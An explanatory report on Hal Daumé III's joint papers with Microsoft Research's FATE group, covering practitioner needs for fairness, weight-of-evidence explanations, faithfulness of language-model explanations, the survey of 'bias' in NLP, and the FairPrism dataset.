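# Hal Daumé III's work with the FATE group at Microsoft Research

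## Daumé at Microsoft Research and the terms of the group's work

Hal Daumé III is a professor of computer science and language science at the University of Maryland. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and on machine learning, in which an algorithm derives a program from examples of inputs and their desired outputs. In June 2017 he took a second job, at Microsoft Research's New York laboratory, where he worked with the FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics in AI) group. He and its members published about ten papers together between 2018 and 2024.

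A system that learns from examples reproduces the patterns in them, including unfair ones, and the engineers who build it may not notice the unfair patterns or may not know what to do about them. Daumé and his co-authors addressed this problem in papers that asked what these engineers need, how to explain a system's decisions to people, what researchers mean when they call a language system "biased", and how to document the data a system learns from. It is harder to establish whether the papers changed what companies do.

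### The FATE group

According to Microsoft Research, Fernando Diaz, a specialist in search and recommendation systems, founded the group in New York with Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach. The exact year is unclear. Microsoft Research created the group's web page, *FATE* (2017), on 20 March 2017, so the group existed before Daumé arrived, though perhaps not long before.

The 2026 version of Microsoft Research's *FATE* page gives the group's aim as computing techniques that are innovative and responsible. The group draws on human-computer interaction, information science, sociology, anthropology, science and technology studies, media studies, political science and law. People in most of these fields study what happens around a technology once it is in use, and a normal training in machine learning includes very little of that. The group also names the Sociotechnical Alignment Center and the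 Social Media Collective as close partners inside Microsoft. "Sociotechnical", a recurring word in this literature, means treating a system and the people and institutions around it as one object of study.

In February 2026 Microsoft Research listed ten people in the group, and Daumé was not among them. Four of the ten matter most for the joint papers:

- Hanna Wallach, the co-founder, is now a vice president and Distinguished Scientist at the company.
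- Jennifer Wortman Vaughan is a computer scientist and Senior Principal Research Manager who worked with Daumé on datasets, on the needs of product teams and on explanation.
- Solon Barocas studies the ethics and policy of AI, especially fairness in machine learning, and co-wrote a textbook on the subject, as Data & Society, a research institute with which he is affiliated, notes in its profile of him.
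- Su Lin Blodgett studies the harms of language technology. She came to the New York laboratory as a summer intern in 2019, moved to Microsoft's Montréal laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher, and is now a principal researcher there.

### Daumé's years at Microsoft

Daumé's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) gives June 2017 as the month he became a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, and it still listed the post as current on 17 December 2023. He had been at Microsoft Research once before, as an intern in the summer of 2003. In a biography he last updated on 2 April 2024, he wrote that he "is also" at Microsoft. By 19 November 2024 he had changed his homepage to "formerly", the word he also uses in *cv + bio* in 2026. If he kept these pages up to date, he left between April and November 2024, after roughly seven years.

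In April 2024 Maryland also made him the first director of AIM, its new AI institute (*UMD Launches Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development*). He was already leading TRAILS, a federally funded institute on trustworthy AI. Leading two institutes may be why he left Microsoft, but that is a guess from the timing.

Daumé kept his University of Maryland professorship while he worked at Microsoft. According to an undated university profile, he was on leave and spending time in two Microsoft groups, machine learning and fairness. The university's *Featured Faculty* series lists his position as a joint appointment. In it, he said he spent 40% of his research time building language systems that help people with tasks, 40% on the social implications of the technology and ways to reduce its harms, 10% on attempts to do both together, and the rest on whatever else excited him. The second 40% presumably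 included work on harms with his Maryland students, so the FATE papers were well under half of his work in these years.

The talks listed on Daumé's website were almost all technical up to 2016, covering subjects such as structured prediction, imitation learning and adapting a system to a new kind of text. In November 2016, seven months before he joined Microsoft, he spoke on "Bias in AI" at a diversity summit in Maryland. One talk is thin evidence, but it suggests that he was already interested in the subject when he joined. He later appeared with the group at public events. In 2020 he took part in a session on the meaning and measurement of bias with Abigail Jacobs, Blodgett, Barocas and Wallach at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and in 2021 he and Crawford taught a tutorial on the social implications of large language models.

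### What he took from the social scientists

Daumé gave his own account of the group in *The FATE of NLP* (Daumé, 2019), a talk at Maryland on 16 October 2019. In the abstract, he described two years of "hanging out with, and working with" people from law, economics, the social sciences and the humanities, as well as other computer scientists. He promised "small pieces" of what he had learned about the risks of harm in NLP systems, the needs of engineers who build machine learning systems, and the gap between how humans and computers construct explanations. Each of these topics corresponds to a joint paper, but only the paper on engineers' needs was already out. The survey of "bias" in NLP came in 2020 and the framework for explanations in 2021, so the talk was partly a report on work in progress.

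The abstract lists topics but no lessons. Daumé came closer to stating one in a 2022 interview with Cindy Moehring, *Human Imperfections in AI with Hal Daumé*, for a University of Arkansas podcast on business ethics. He recalled a joke from graduate school that in machine learning, God gives you a matrix and your job is to do something with it. He had come to think the joke described what goes wrong in the field, where researchers start from data that somebody has already stripped of context and so turn a problem about a system in society into a purely technical one. Daumé granted that this abstraction had advanced research a great deal, but he objected to people who rely on it alone and then release the result into the world.

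Daumé gave the example of a car maker whose voice recognition worked well for men and badly for women, apparently because computer science laboratories had collected much of the speech from their own members, who were mostly men. He accepted the engineer's view that the data were unrepresentative and that more should be collected, but added that the data were lopsided because the laboratories were. He resisted treating data as the main or only cause of such failures.

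He also found science and technology studies more useful than political philosophy. In 2021 he taught a computer science course at Maryland in which about half the reading was political philosophy. He came away thinking there was a gap between much of this writing and the problems people actually face, which he said do not include the trolley problem. In science and technology studies, scholars such as Anna Lauren Hoffmann criticize particular technologies for their effects on society.

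By then, his public talks often covered bringing in people who know the subject matter. He discussed it with Sam Charrington in July 2020 on TWIML's *Language (Technology) Is Power* (2020), a podcast episode named after the survey of "bias". They also talked about two ways language enters machine learning, through how people use it to interact with the world and through how people "do" language.

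Besides his work in FATE, a research group, Daumé had a role closer to Microsoft's products in Aether, the company-wide body for AI ethics. He told Moehring that Aether includes lawyers, personnel staff, data scientists and engineers as well as researchers. He spent much of his time for Aether advising the people on product teams who were responsible for spotting ethical problems. He gave speech recognition as an example. Researchers at Stanford had found that systems from about five large companies, including Microsoft, transcribed African American speakers less accurately than white speakers. Daumé and his colleagues wanted to do more than fix that one disparity, because English varies by region and social group everywhere, and other languages vary too. The teams therefore needed linguists who knew the local variation. Engineers often don't know where to find such linguists, but someone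 in Aether might. Daumé thought this arrangement worked better than anything the company had tried before, though he admitted that things still went wrong. This is an insider's impression, and he gave no figures to support it.

### The joint papers and the question of credit

The table lists the main papers that Daumé wrote with members of the group. The entries up to 2023 come from his CV, and the last one comes from his 2024 homepage. The fourth column names only FATE's founders and people on its February 2026 list, so it may miss some who belonged to the group at the time. The table leaves out a few technical papers on reinforcement learning that he wrote with Miroslav Dudík, who is also in FATE.

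| Year | First author | Question | FATE co-authors | Daumé's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Timnit Gebru | What should the makers of a dataset tell its users? | Wortman Vaughan, Wallach, Crawford | 6th of 7 |
| 2019 | Kenneth Holstein | What do product teams need to build fairer systems? | Wortman Vaughan, Dudík, Wallach | 3rd of 5 |
| 2020 | Su Lin Blodgett | What do NLP researchers mean by "bias"? | Blodgett, Barocas, Wallach | 3rd of 4 |
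| 2020 | Asia Biega | How can personalized services comply with a legal limit on personal data? | Diaz | 3rd of 5 |
| 2021 | David Alvarez-Melis | Can explanations of a model follow the way people explain things? | Wallach, Wortman Vaughan | 3rd of 5 |
| 2021 | Solon Barocas | What does responsible computing require in a pandemic and after it? | Barocas, Crawford, Dudík, Olteanu, Wortman Vaughan, Wallach | 5th of 15 |
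| 2022 | Kaitlyn Zhou | How do people evaluate computer-generated text, and on what assumptions? | Blodgett, Olteanu | 4th of 6 |
| 2023 | Eve Fleisig | How can one evaluate fairness-related harms in generated text? | Blodgett, Olteanu, Wallach | 5th of 9 |
| 2023 | Arjun Subramonian | How do researchers conceive of NLP tasks and of success at them? | Blodgett | 3rd of 4 |
| 2024 | Jay Cunningham | How do failures of language technology affect speakers of African American Language? | Blodgett, Wallach | 4th of 6 |

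Computer scientists usually list the person who did most of the work first and often list the senior supervisor last. Daumé is neither first nor last on any of these ten papers, though he is usually last on papers by his own doctoral students. Wallach or Wortman Vaughan is last on the papers by Holstein, Blodgett, Alvarez-Melis and Cunningham. Daumé therefore appears to have been a regular contributor who was not in charge.

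The order of the names doesn't show much more than that. The pandemic article lists its fifteen authors alphabetically, with Wortman Vaughan under V, and Fleisig's paper lists her first and her co-authors alphabetically after her, so Daumé is fifth on both papers because of his surname. Even when authors rank themselves by contribution, the ranking doesn't show what each of them did. A third author may have supplied the original idea or may have commented on drafts.

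Junior people led much of this work. Blodgett was an intern when she worked with Barocas, Daumé and Wallach in the summer of 2019, and the four published their survey the next year with her name first. Interns and students led several of the other papers. The findings therefore belong to all the authors jointly, and anyone who wants Daumé's own opinions has to go to his talks and interviews.

Two of the ten differ somewhat from the rest. Biega and her co-authors, who included the legal scholar Michèle Finck, wrote in 2020 about data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that an organization may process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. A shop that posts parcels can apply the rule easily because it needs an address but not a date of birth. The rule is harder to apply to personalization. A service that recommends films can often get slightly better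 results from a longer viewing history, so what counts as "necessary" depends on how good somebody decides the recommendations have to be. The paper's title, *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, describes the task of turning the legal principle into something a programmer can implement and test.

*Responsible Computing During COVID-19 and Beyond* appeared in 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Six of Daumé's fourteen co-authors were still on FATE's list in 2026. Because so many of the group's members co-wrote it, the article is the closest of the ten to a collective statement.

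### Two kinds of harm

Much of the joint work relies on a distinction between two kinds of harm that Barocas and colleagues, and Crawford, drew in 2017. An *allocational harm* occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between social groups. A *representational harm* occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a social group or fails to recognize that the group exists.

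Daumé described a clear case of each to Moehring, though without using these terms. A large technology company built a program to filter job applications and trained it on its past hiring. The program rejected the women, which is allocational harm because they stood to lose a chance at a job. In the other case, an image-labelling tool tagged a photograph of African American people as gorillas. The label repeated an old racist insult, though nobody was refused anything. The developers blocked the tool from producing the word. This stopped the insult but did not fix its cause, and the tool could no longer label photographs of actual gorillas.

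An auditor can count allocational harms, at least in principle, by comparing how many men and women get through the filter. Counting is much less useful for representational harms, because somebody has to argue that a given output demeans people, and the argument will draw on history that isn't in the data. Some failures are also hard to classify until one knows how people use the system. If a speech recognizer mistranscribes Black speakers and an employer uses it to screen interviews, the harm is allocational. If a voice assistant at home makes the same errors, nobody loses a job opportunity, but Black users may well feel that its makers did not have speakers like them in mind.

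## What people who build AI systems need on fairness and explanation

By 2019 computer scientists had proposed many statistical definitions of fairness and many algorithms for meeting them. They worked mostly on problems such as hiring and predicting who will reoffend, where an auditor can compare error rates between groups. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, asked commercial product teams what help they needed. The researchers knew of only one earlier study of this kind, by Michael Veale and others, which covered the public sector.

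### How the researchers asked

Kenneth Holstein began the work as a summer intern at Microsoft Research. He, Daumé and their three co-authors interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 large companies. They counted as a practitioner anyone, in any role, on a team that builds products or services using machine learning. They first interviewed six product managers for half an hour each, which helped them decide what to ask the other 29 people. Those later interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered fairness at every stage of the practitioners' work, from gathering data to repairing a finished product.

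In the main round, the interviewers asked people to recall a time when their team had run into a fairness problem, then to imagine going back with a magical oracle that would answer any question. This let people describe what they needed without worrying about whether a solution existed. One engineer, who worked on automated essay scoring, wanted to know which schools to collect essays from. The system needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but these were rare in the data, and the team didn't want to score every essay to find them.

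The researchers found interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each contact passes the invitation on to others. They started with teams whose products had been in the news for bias and with contacts at more than 30 companies. Many people declined because they feared leaks to the press, worried about trade secrets or distrusted researchers. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that those who agreed were probably unusually motivated, so they present the findings as obstacles that people meet even when they want to improve fairness. That is reasonable, but the interviews can't show how common this motivation is.

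The researchers then ran an anonymous survey to check the themes on a broader population. Of the 287 people who started it, 267 finished at least one section beyond the questions about themselves. The researchers again used snowball sampling, along with social media and online forums, so the sample is larger but has much the same selection problem. Because some questions depended on earlier answers, many of the percentages describe only part of the 267.

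### Where the teams and the research differed

Most interviewees said their teams turned to the data first to fix fairness problems, whereas algorithms for removing bias usually took the dataset as fixed and adjusted the model. In the survey, 65% of respondents had some control over what data their team collected or selected. 21%, or about 56 people, worked on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem. The most common remedy was collecting more training data, which 73% of those teams had done. A developer on an image-captioning team said it could take two weeks to learn whether a new batch had helped. When the same team's captioner labelled female doctors as nurses, the team traced the error to the training data but fixed it by replacing both words with "healthcare professional".

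Most auditing methods also required a company to know the race or gender of each person in its data, but many teams didn't have this information. School policies and privacy law in the United States typically stop education companies from collecting such details about pupils. Demographic figures for a whole school are a poor substitute if only its gifted or remedial pupils use the product. One team working on automated hiring built a program, the "SETHtimator", to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses. The team decided against using it. It was buggy, and interviewees worried that such guesses would introduce new biases.

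Even with good demographic data, a team has to know which groups to compare. Race and gender are the groupings usually considered, but for essay scoring the important division may be between native and non-native speakers. Customers complained that one image captioner misidentified major celebrities from some countries, and a developer said that nobody on the team knew what they all looked like. Teams therefore tended to learn about problems from complaints. One engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release, despite running user studies.

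Chatbots, search engines and tutoring programs posed a different problem, because a single model's error rate is a poor measure of a long exchange with a user. One interviewee wanted to simulate conversations to find the points where a chatbot becomes risky. Judging which search results are fairer also requires deciding what a search engine is for. One search team tried to change its image results for "CEO", which were mostly white men, and learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical for the company to "manipulate" results.

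Interviewees often did this work on their own initiative and in their own time. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Holstein and colleagues also asked how useful various kinds of help would be, and the table gives the answers.

| Kind of help | Share of respondents asked | "Very" or "extremely" useful |
|---|---|---|
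| Communication between data collectors and model developers | 79% | 52% |
| Identifying which groups to consider | 80% | 62% |
| Designing test sets that reveal unfairness | 70% | 66% |
| Pooling knowledge of fairness problems across teams | 71% | 67% |
| Auditing without individual demographic data | 69% | 70% |
| Finding other instances of a reported problem | 70% | 62% |
| Reducing human bias in labelling or scoring | 79% | 69% |

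The answers are weak evidence about which tool to build first, because they are all fairly close together and it is easy to call a hypothetical tool useful. The figures on what teams had already done are more informative.

One could also object that the study asked builders what they need and left out the people their products harm. The two groups do have different priorities. In a survey by Maurice Jakesch and others, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy. But Holstein and colleagues argued only that fairness tools won't change products if they don't fit the circumstances of the people who have to use them, which can be true even if practitioners are wrong about what is fair.

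### Teams that build on language models

The interviews took place before most companies built products on large language models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Holstein, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan are among its nine authors, so it is not an independent check on the 2019 paper.

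They found progress. In the early studies, many teams did no fairness testing or improvised it, while many practitioners in studies after 2023 described established procedures. Specialist jobs have appeared, and more teams use public software for measuring fairness. The old complaints persist, though. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often rank such work below other AI development, and more than 100 describe tools or guidelines too abstract for daily use. Most of the evidence for both the progress and the complaints is what staff told researchers. Interviews were used in 106 of the papers, and only two ran controlled experiments. Recruiting participants hasn't become much easier. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) drew its interviewees from LinkedIn and personal contacts, and warns that volunteers may care more about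 fairness than most practitioners do.

Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI, because most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning. The best direct evidence comes from *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), by Harvey, Sheng, Blodgett, Wallach and others. In the summer of 2024 they interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. By then researchers had published many datasets and tests for representational harm, including FairPrism, a 2023 dataset from Fleisig, Daumé and others. These partly relieved the shortage of such measures that Holstein's interviewees had complained about.

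Yet no published instrument had more than two users among the 12 participants. All 12 had rejected instruments that didn't fit their product. A list of racial stereotypes, for instance, may have little to do with what a workplace assistant produces. Some instruments measured the wrong thing. For example, one participant examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Half the participants were uncomfortable using public test data, since a model may have been trained on it and learned the answers. Participants also lacked time to search for suitable tests, and some put off measuring harms that they had no clear way to fix.

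Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define the harm precisely before building a test for it, and that they build the test so others can adapt it. But adapting it takes time and expertise, which the participants lacked. The sample is small and probably skewed towards people who had had trouble. The researchers sent cold emails to 73 practitioners, which led to one interview. They don't claim to know how common the problems are.

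Although the technology has changed, practitioners still struggle to know what to check and still need tests that suit their particular product. But the 2019 finding about data may no longer hold. A team that rents a language model from another company usually can't choose its training data, so collecting better data is mostly somebody else's job. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) worked with existing models by writing instructions for them and fitting them into products. Deng and colleagues report that companies along the supply chain often can't see one another's data or design decisions.

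### Explanation as weight of evidence

Holstein's interviewees often struggled to find the cause of an unfair result, especially when they regarded the model as a black box. Well-known tools such as LIME and SHAP already scored how much each feature of the input contributed to a prediction, but practitioners often misread the output of such tools. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) started instead from how people explain things to each other. Most of the same group, including Daumé, later published a fuller version, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), which included a user study.

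They took five principles for explanations from philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences. People explain by contrast, as when a doctor says that a fever fits flu better than a cold, so an explanation should show why the model gave one answer instead of another. It should also account for every alternative, proceed in simple steps, use quantities that people easily understand, and include only the most relevant facts.

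The authors' way of meeting these principles was the weight of evidence, a measure that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and that the statistician I. J. Good later popularized. For a hypothesis h, a rival h′ and some evidence e, it is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

where P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if h is true. A positive value favours h and a negative one favours h′. The formula fits into Bayes' rule, by which P(h | e) equals P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e). Writing the same rule for h′ and dividing one by the other removes P(e), and taking logarithms gives

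log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

The left side is the log odds after seeing the evidence. On the right are the log odds beforehand and the weight of evidence.

Suppose a clinic sees one case of flu for every four colds, so the prior odds of flu are 1 to 4. A patient has a fever, which is three times as likely with flu as with a cold, and aching muscles, which are twice as likely. If the two symptoms are independent among flu patients and among cold patients, the odds of flu become 1/4 × 3 × 2 = 3/2, a probability of 60%. Taking natural logarithms turns this product into a sum, −1.39 + 1.10 + 0.69 ≈ 0.4. A doctor could see from the sum that the fever counted for more than the aches and that together they outweighed the low prior odds of flu.

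If aches and fever tend to occur together, multiplying by 2 counts some of the evidence twice. The second ratio must instead compare how common aches are among flu patients with a fever and among cold patients with a fever. If this ratio is only 1.2, the odds of flu become 1/4 × 3 × 1.2 = 0.9, a probability of about 47%, so a cold is now slightly more likely. The order in which the doctor considers the symptoms doesn't change the total, but it may change how much each symptom is credited with.

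When there are many possible answers, the method rules them out one group at a time. It might first show why the model predicted a viral disease rather than a bacterial one, and then why it predicted flu rather than another viral disease.

Many models never compute the probability of the evidence given the answer, which is a serious practical difficulty. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the original model's predictions and use it to estimate these probabilities. Where they can't estimate how features depend on one another, they treat the features as independent given the answer, which risks the double counting just described. Their estimates improved with more data, but both models in that experiment assumed independence, so it didn't measure how much error a wrong assumption would cause. In a separate test, small changes to the input altered their explanations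 no more than they altered those from LIME and SHAP on all but one dataset.

### The user study and its successors

Ten practitioners, chosen at random from 41 survey respondents, tried a tool based on the method. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used it to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven correctly answered the questions that called for step-by-step explanations. One participant described these explanations as a "story of how the prediction was made".

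Seven participants also struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored or misused them. This is awkward because separating the prior from the evidence is supposed to be one of the method's advantages. The paper notes that participants still answered questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps by using the displayed probabilities without understanding the concept. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with a negative value of the feature.

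The paper calls the study an initial evaluation. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that people do better with weight of evidence than with LIME or SHAP. Tim Miller, whose survey of human explanation had inspired the five principles, later argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that decision-support software should offer evidence for and against a person's own hypotheses, and he listed weight of evidence as one tool for doing so. Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea experimentally in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who received evidence for and against hypotheses decided more accurately and relied less on the machine than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were slightly more prone to under-rely on the machine than the recommendation group.

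The 2021 method also had limited use for complex data such as images, as the paper acknowledged. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that combines weight of evidence with recognizable visual concepts and shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, but a convincing explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, a Maryland paper, Zhao and Daumé (2025) adapted weight of evidence to test one requirement of faithfulness, that an explanation should support the model's answer more than the opposite answer.

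In their example about fake hotel reviews, GPT-4 could cite a review's heavy use of positive language as a reason to call it either genuine or fake. To detect such cases, Zhao and Daumé score an explanation by how much the log odds a model assigns to its own answer change once it is given the explanation. A score below zero means that the explanation lowered the odds of the answer it was meant to justify.

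They tested three open models on hotel and product reviews after training them to recognize fake ones. By this measure, 85.6% of Mistral's explanations were inconsistent, as were 75.4% of Llama 2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's. (The abstract's "more than 62%" rounds up the lowest figure.) These are small models from 2023 and 2024, tested on one task with two possible answers, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

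The two authors then trained the models to prefer their higher-scoring explanations. Average scores rose for all three models, though Mistral's stayed below zero on the hotel reviews. To check faithfulness, they trained a "student" model on a few of the original model's answers and explanations, and tested how well it predicted the original model's answers to new reviews. The student's accuracy score was 1.5 to 9.7 points out of 100 higher with the improved explanations than with those from before this training.

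A model could still give a consistent explanation that is false. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank had already objected that many tests of faithfulness measure "self-consistency" instead, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) reports. Zhao and Daumé call consistency necessary for faithfulness, but they ran the student test because consistency may not be sufficient. That test is also indirect, since an explanation might help a student predict answers without describing how the model produced them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to check a measure against, and recommends using several measures together. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that current measures reflect different notions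 of faithfulness.

The score also depends on the prompt's wording. When Zhao and Daumé rephrased the prompt, the rankings of explanations sometimes correlated only moderately, with one estimate between 0.21 and 0.33, where 1 means identical order. They consider the measure relatively robust, which seems fair for comparing large sets of explanations but generous for judging a single one. The method also needs the probabilities behind a model's answers, so a product team can't apply it directly to a commercial model whose provider doesn't share them.

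## What counts as bias in language technology

Researchers have used the phrase "racial bias" for at least three things that language systems do. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. In some embeddings, names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans do. Some sentiment analysis programs, which score the emotion in a text, score sentences with African American names differently from sentences with European American names. Some toxic language detectors rate tweets as more offensive if they contain features of African American Language (AAL), the language varieties associated with Black communities in the United States.

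*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and Wallach, 2020), a survey of research on "bias" in NLP, begins with examples involving embeddings, sentiment scores and toxicity scores. The embeddings and sentiment scores concern text about Black people, while the toxicity scores affect text that Black people write. A toxicity filter can get someone's posts deleted. An embedding can harm someone's job prospects, for example, only through a product that uses it, so the harm depends on the product.

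### The argument

The four authors argue that "bias" is a normative word, because calling a system biased means judging its behaviour to be bad, not just reporting that two numbers differ. Whoever makes that judgement has to explain what the system does that is harmful, in what way and to whom. The authors call this normative reasoning, and their survey found that researchers often leave it out. Readers then can't check whether a measure captures the harm the researchers are worried about. The survey also found many measures that didn't fit the aims researchers did state. The authors conclude that researchers should spell out their reasons, however obvious these seem.

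A researcher can pick a good measure without explaining why, so a missing explanation doesn't necessarily mean the measure is bad. The argument therefore depends heavily on the survey's evidence of mismatches between measures and aims.

The authors value research on gaps in accuracy, such as when a program analyses the grammar of AAL less accurately than that of other English. One could also object that such a gap is a defect engineers should fix, with no moral argument needed, but closing it isn't good for everyone in every use. The authors ask, for example, whether a system helps institutions to watch or censor a community, and a program that understands AAL better could make that easier.

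### The 146 papers

The authors searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers, for papers available before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They excluded research on speech and papers that used the keywords in other senses, such as media bias. They also followed citations in both directions to find more papers. The final set had 146 papers, 54 of which dealt with embeddings.

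They then sorted each paper by its motive and by the technique it proposed for measuring or reducing bias. A paper could fall into several categories. One category, "questionable correlations", covers links between a system's output and features of language typical of a social group.

| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with this kind of technique |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms other than stereotyping | 52 | 43 |
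| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Vague or missing | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and similar overviews | 20 | 20 |

Allocational harms are the best evidence of a mismatch. Thirty papers mentioned harms such as losing a job or a loan, but only four papers proposed a technique that dealt with them. The appendix lists only two of those four among the thirty, so the true mismatch is larger. However, six of the thirty were surveys or frameworks, which one wouldn't expect to propose a technique. Researchers often wrote that stereotypes in embeddings might end up in software that filters résumés, and then measured only the embeddings.

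Blodgett and colleagues also report that 32% of the papers showed no apparent normative concern, often because the researchers cared about system performance instead. This figure is probably too high. It equals the share of papers motivated by "questionable correlations" (47 of 146), but the appendix also lists about two thirds of those 47 under some kind of harm.

The coding is hard to check. The authors explain their rules but don't report how often two people agreed when coding the same paper separately. Small details could also decide a paper's category. They put one paper on chatbots under "questionable correlations" because of a single sentence, and say they would otherwise have called its motive vague. They also had to code several of their own earlier papers. Coding errors could easily change the count of 23 vague papers by a few, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between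 30 and 4.

### Testing for harm downstream

Perhaps researchers avoided allocational harms because these are so hard to test. A laboratory can measure bias in an embedding in an afternoon, but it usually can't study an employer's hiring decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested hundreds of trained models and found no correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in applications that held across tasks and languages. According to *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), many researchers still measured embeddings instead of testing applications, at least when studying gender bias.

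Researchers can measure harm more directly by simulating the decision. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans tested ten large language models on two tasks in which a model's predictions determine who gets an opportunity. Common bias metrics, such as the average gap in scores between groups, didn't reliably capture the unequal outcomes. If an employer interviews only the top few candidates, for example, two groups with similar average scores can still be very unevenly represented among them. An earlier version of the study, *The Mismeasure of Man and Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024), proposed a measure based on allocation that tracked the outcomes better, including in résumé screening. Such simulations can test downstream harm to some extent, but they leave out recruiters who ignore or overrule the software.

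### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Researchers should draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. A demeaning stereotype is bad even if it never reaches a résumé filter.
- They should state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.
- They should study how people in affected communities actually use language and technology, and question the power that technologists have over those communities. This includes asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

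The authors apply these to AAL. Earlier researchers, including Blodgett herself, had shown that many NLP programs work less well on AAL, but had treated it as another kind of difficult text. Sociolinguists have shown that AAL has its own consistent grammar, yet many people still hear it as bad English, and its speakers suffer for this in schools, in court and when they look for housing. A toxicity filter that marks AAL as offensive repeats this old prejudice, and may also remove AAL speakers' posts or push them to write differently. The authors retell a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who asked why the company's speech recognition team wasn't working on African American English. The boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market".

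It is unclear how to turn all this into measurements. An engineer can't test whether a project has "reimagined" power relations, and a researcher can satisfy the second recommendation on paper by adding a paragraph to the introduction. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) took a more technical approach in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. They combined the many existing fairness metrics into three general ones and showed that different parameter choices explain why the metrics' results differ. This is useful, but researchers still need a way to decide which choice fits the harm in question. Blodgett and colleagues were asking how to make that decision, and later joint papers tried to answer the question in particular cases.

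### FairPrism and disagreement about harm

*FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 5,000 examples of AI-generated English text, each with the human input that prompted it. It is limited to harms concerning gender and sexuality so that it can cover them in depth. Half the examples are replies, as from a chatbot, and half continue the user's own text, as when a program helps write an email.

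The annotators rated how far each input and output stereotyped or demeaned people, on a scale of "not at all", "somewhat" and "very". They also recorded which group the text targeted, whether it generalized about the group, and whether the output agreed with, disagreed with or ignored a harmful input. In one example, a user doesn't see why people say women should stay in the kitchen, and the system answers that women are nurturing. A program that looks only for offensive words could easily miss this. The annotators also said which applications the output would deter them from using. In 1,394 of the 15,000 annotations, they objected to an output for writing emails but not for creative writing, and in 750 they did the reverse.

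Many older datasets combine the annotators' answers into a single label, which hides disagreement. FairPrism keeps the judgements of all three people who annotated each example, so a team can decide to flag a text if one person finds it demeaning, or only if two do. Three people are too few to show how a whole community would react, but the researchers chose their 206 crowdworkers to resemble the population of the United States, although Hispanic people were underrepresented. Of the crowdworkers, 36% identified as LGBTQ+.

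Separating the harms revealed differences between classifiers that did not show in their overall scores. Fleisig and colleagues compared three hate-speech classifiers that scored between 0.58 and 0.60 overall, where 1 is perfect. On texts that stereotyped people without demeaning them, one classifier was right 64% of the time and the other two only 25% and 22%.

FairPrism largely follows the second recommendation, since its makers define each harm and say what they left out, including allocational harm. But it covers only English, mostly as people use it in the United States, and anyone who wants the data has to apply to Microsoft. The company restricts access partly because someone could use the examples to train a hate speech generator.

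### The work of being understood

The third recommendation was to start from people's experience. The Stanford researchers who compared speech recognition systems found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, but these rates don't measure how the errors affect people. For *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities* (2024), Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues interviewed 19 African American speakers of AAL between July and September 2021. Most of them talked about voice assistants.

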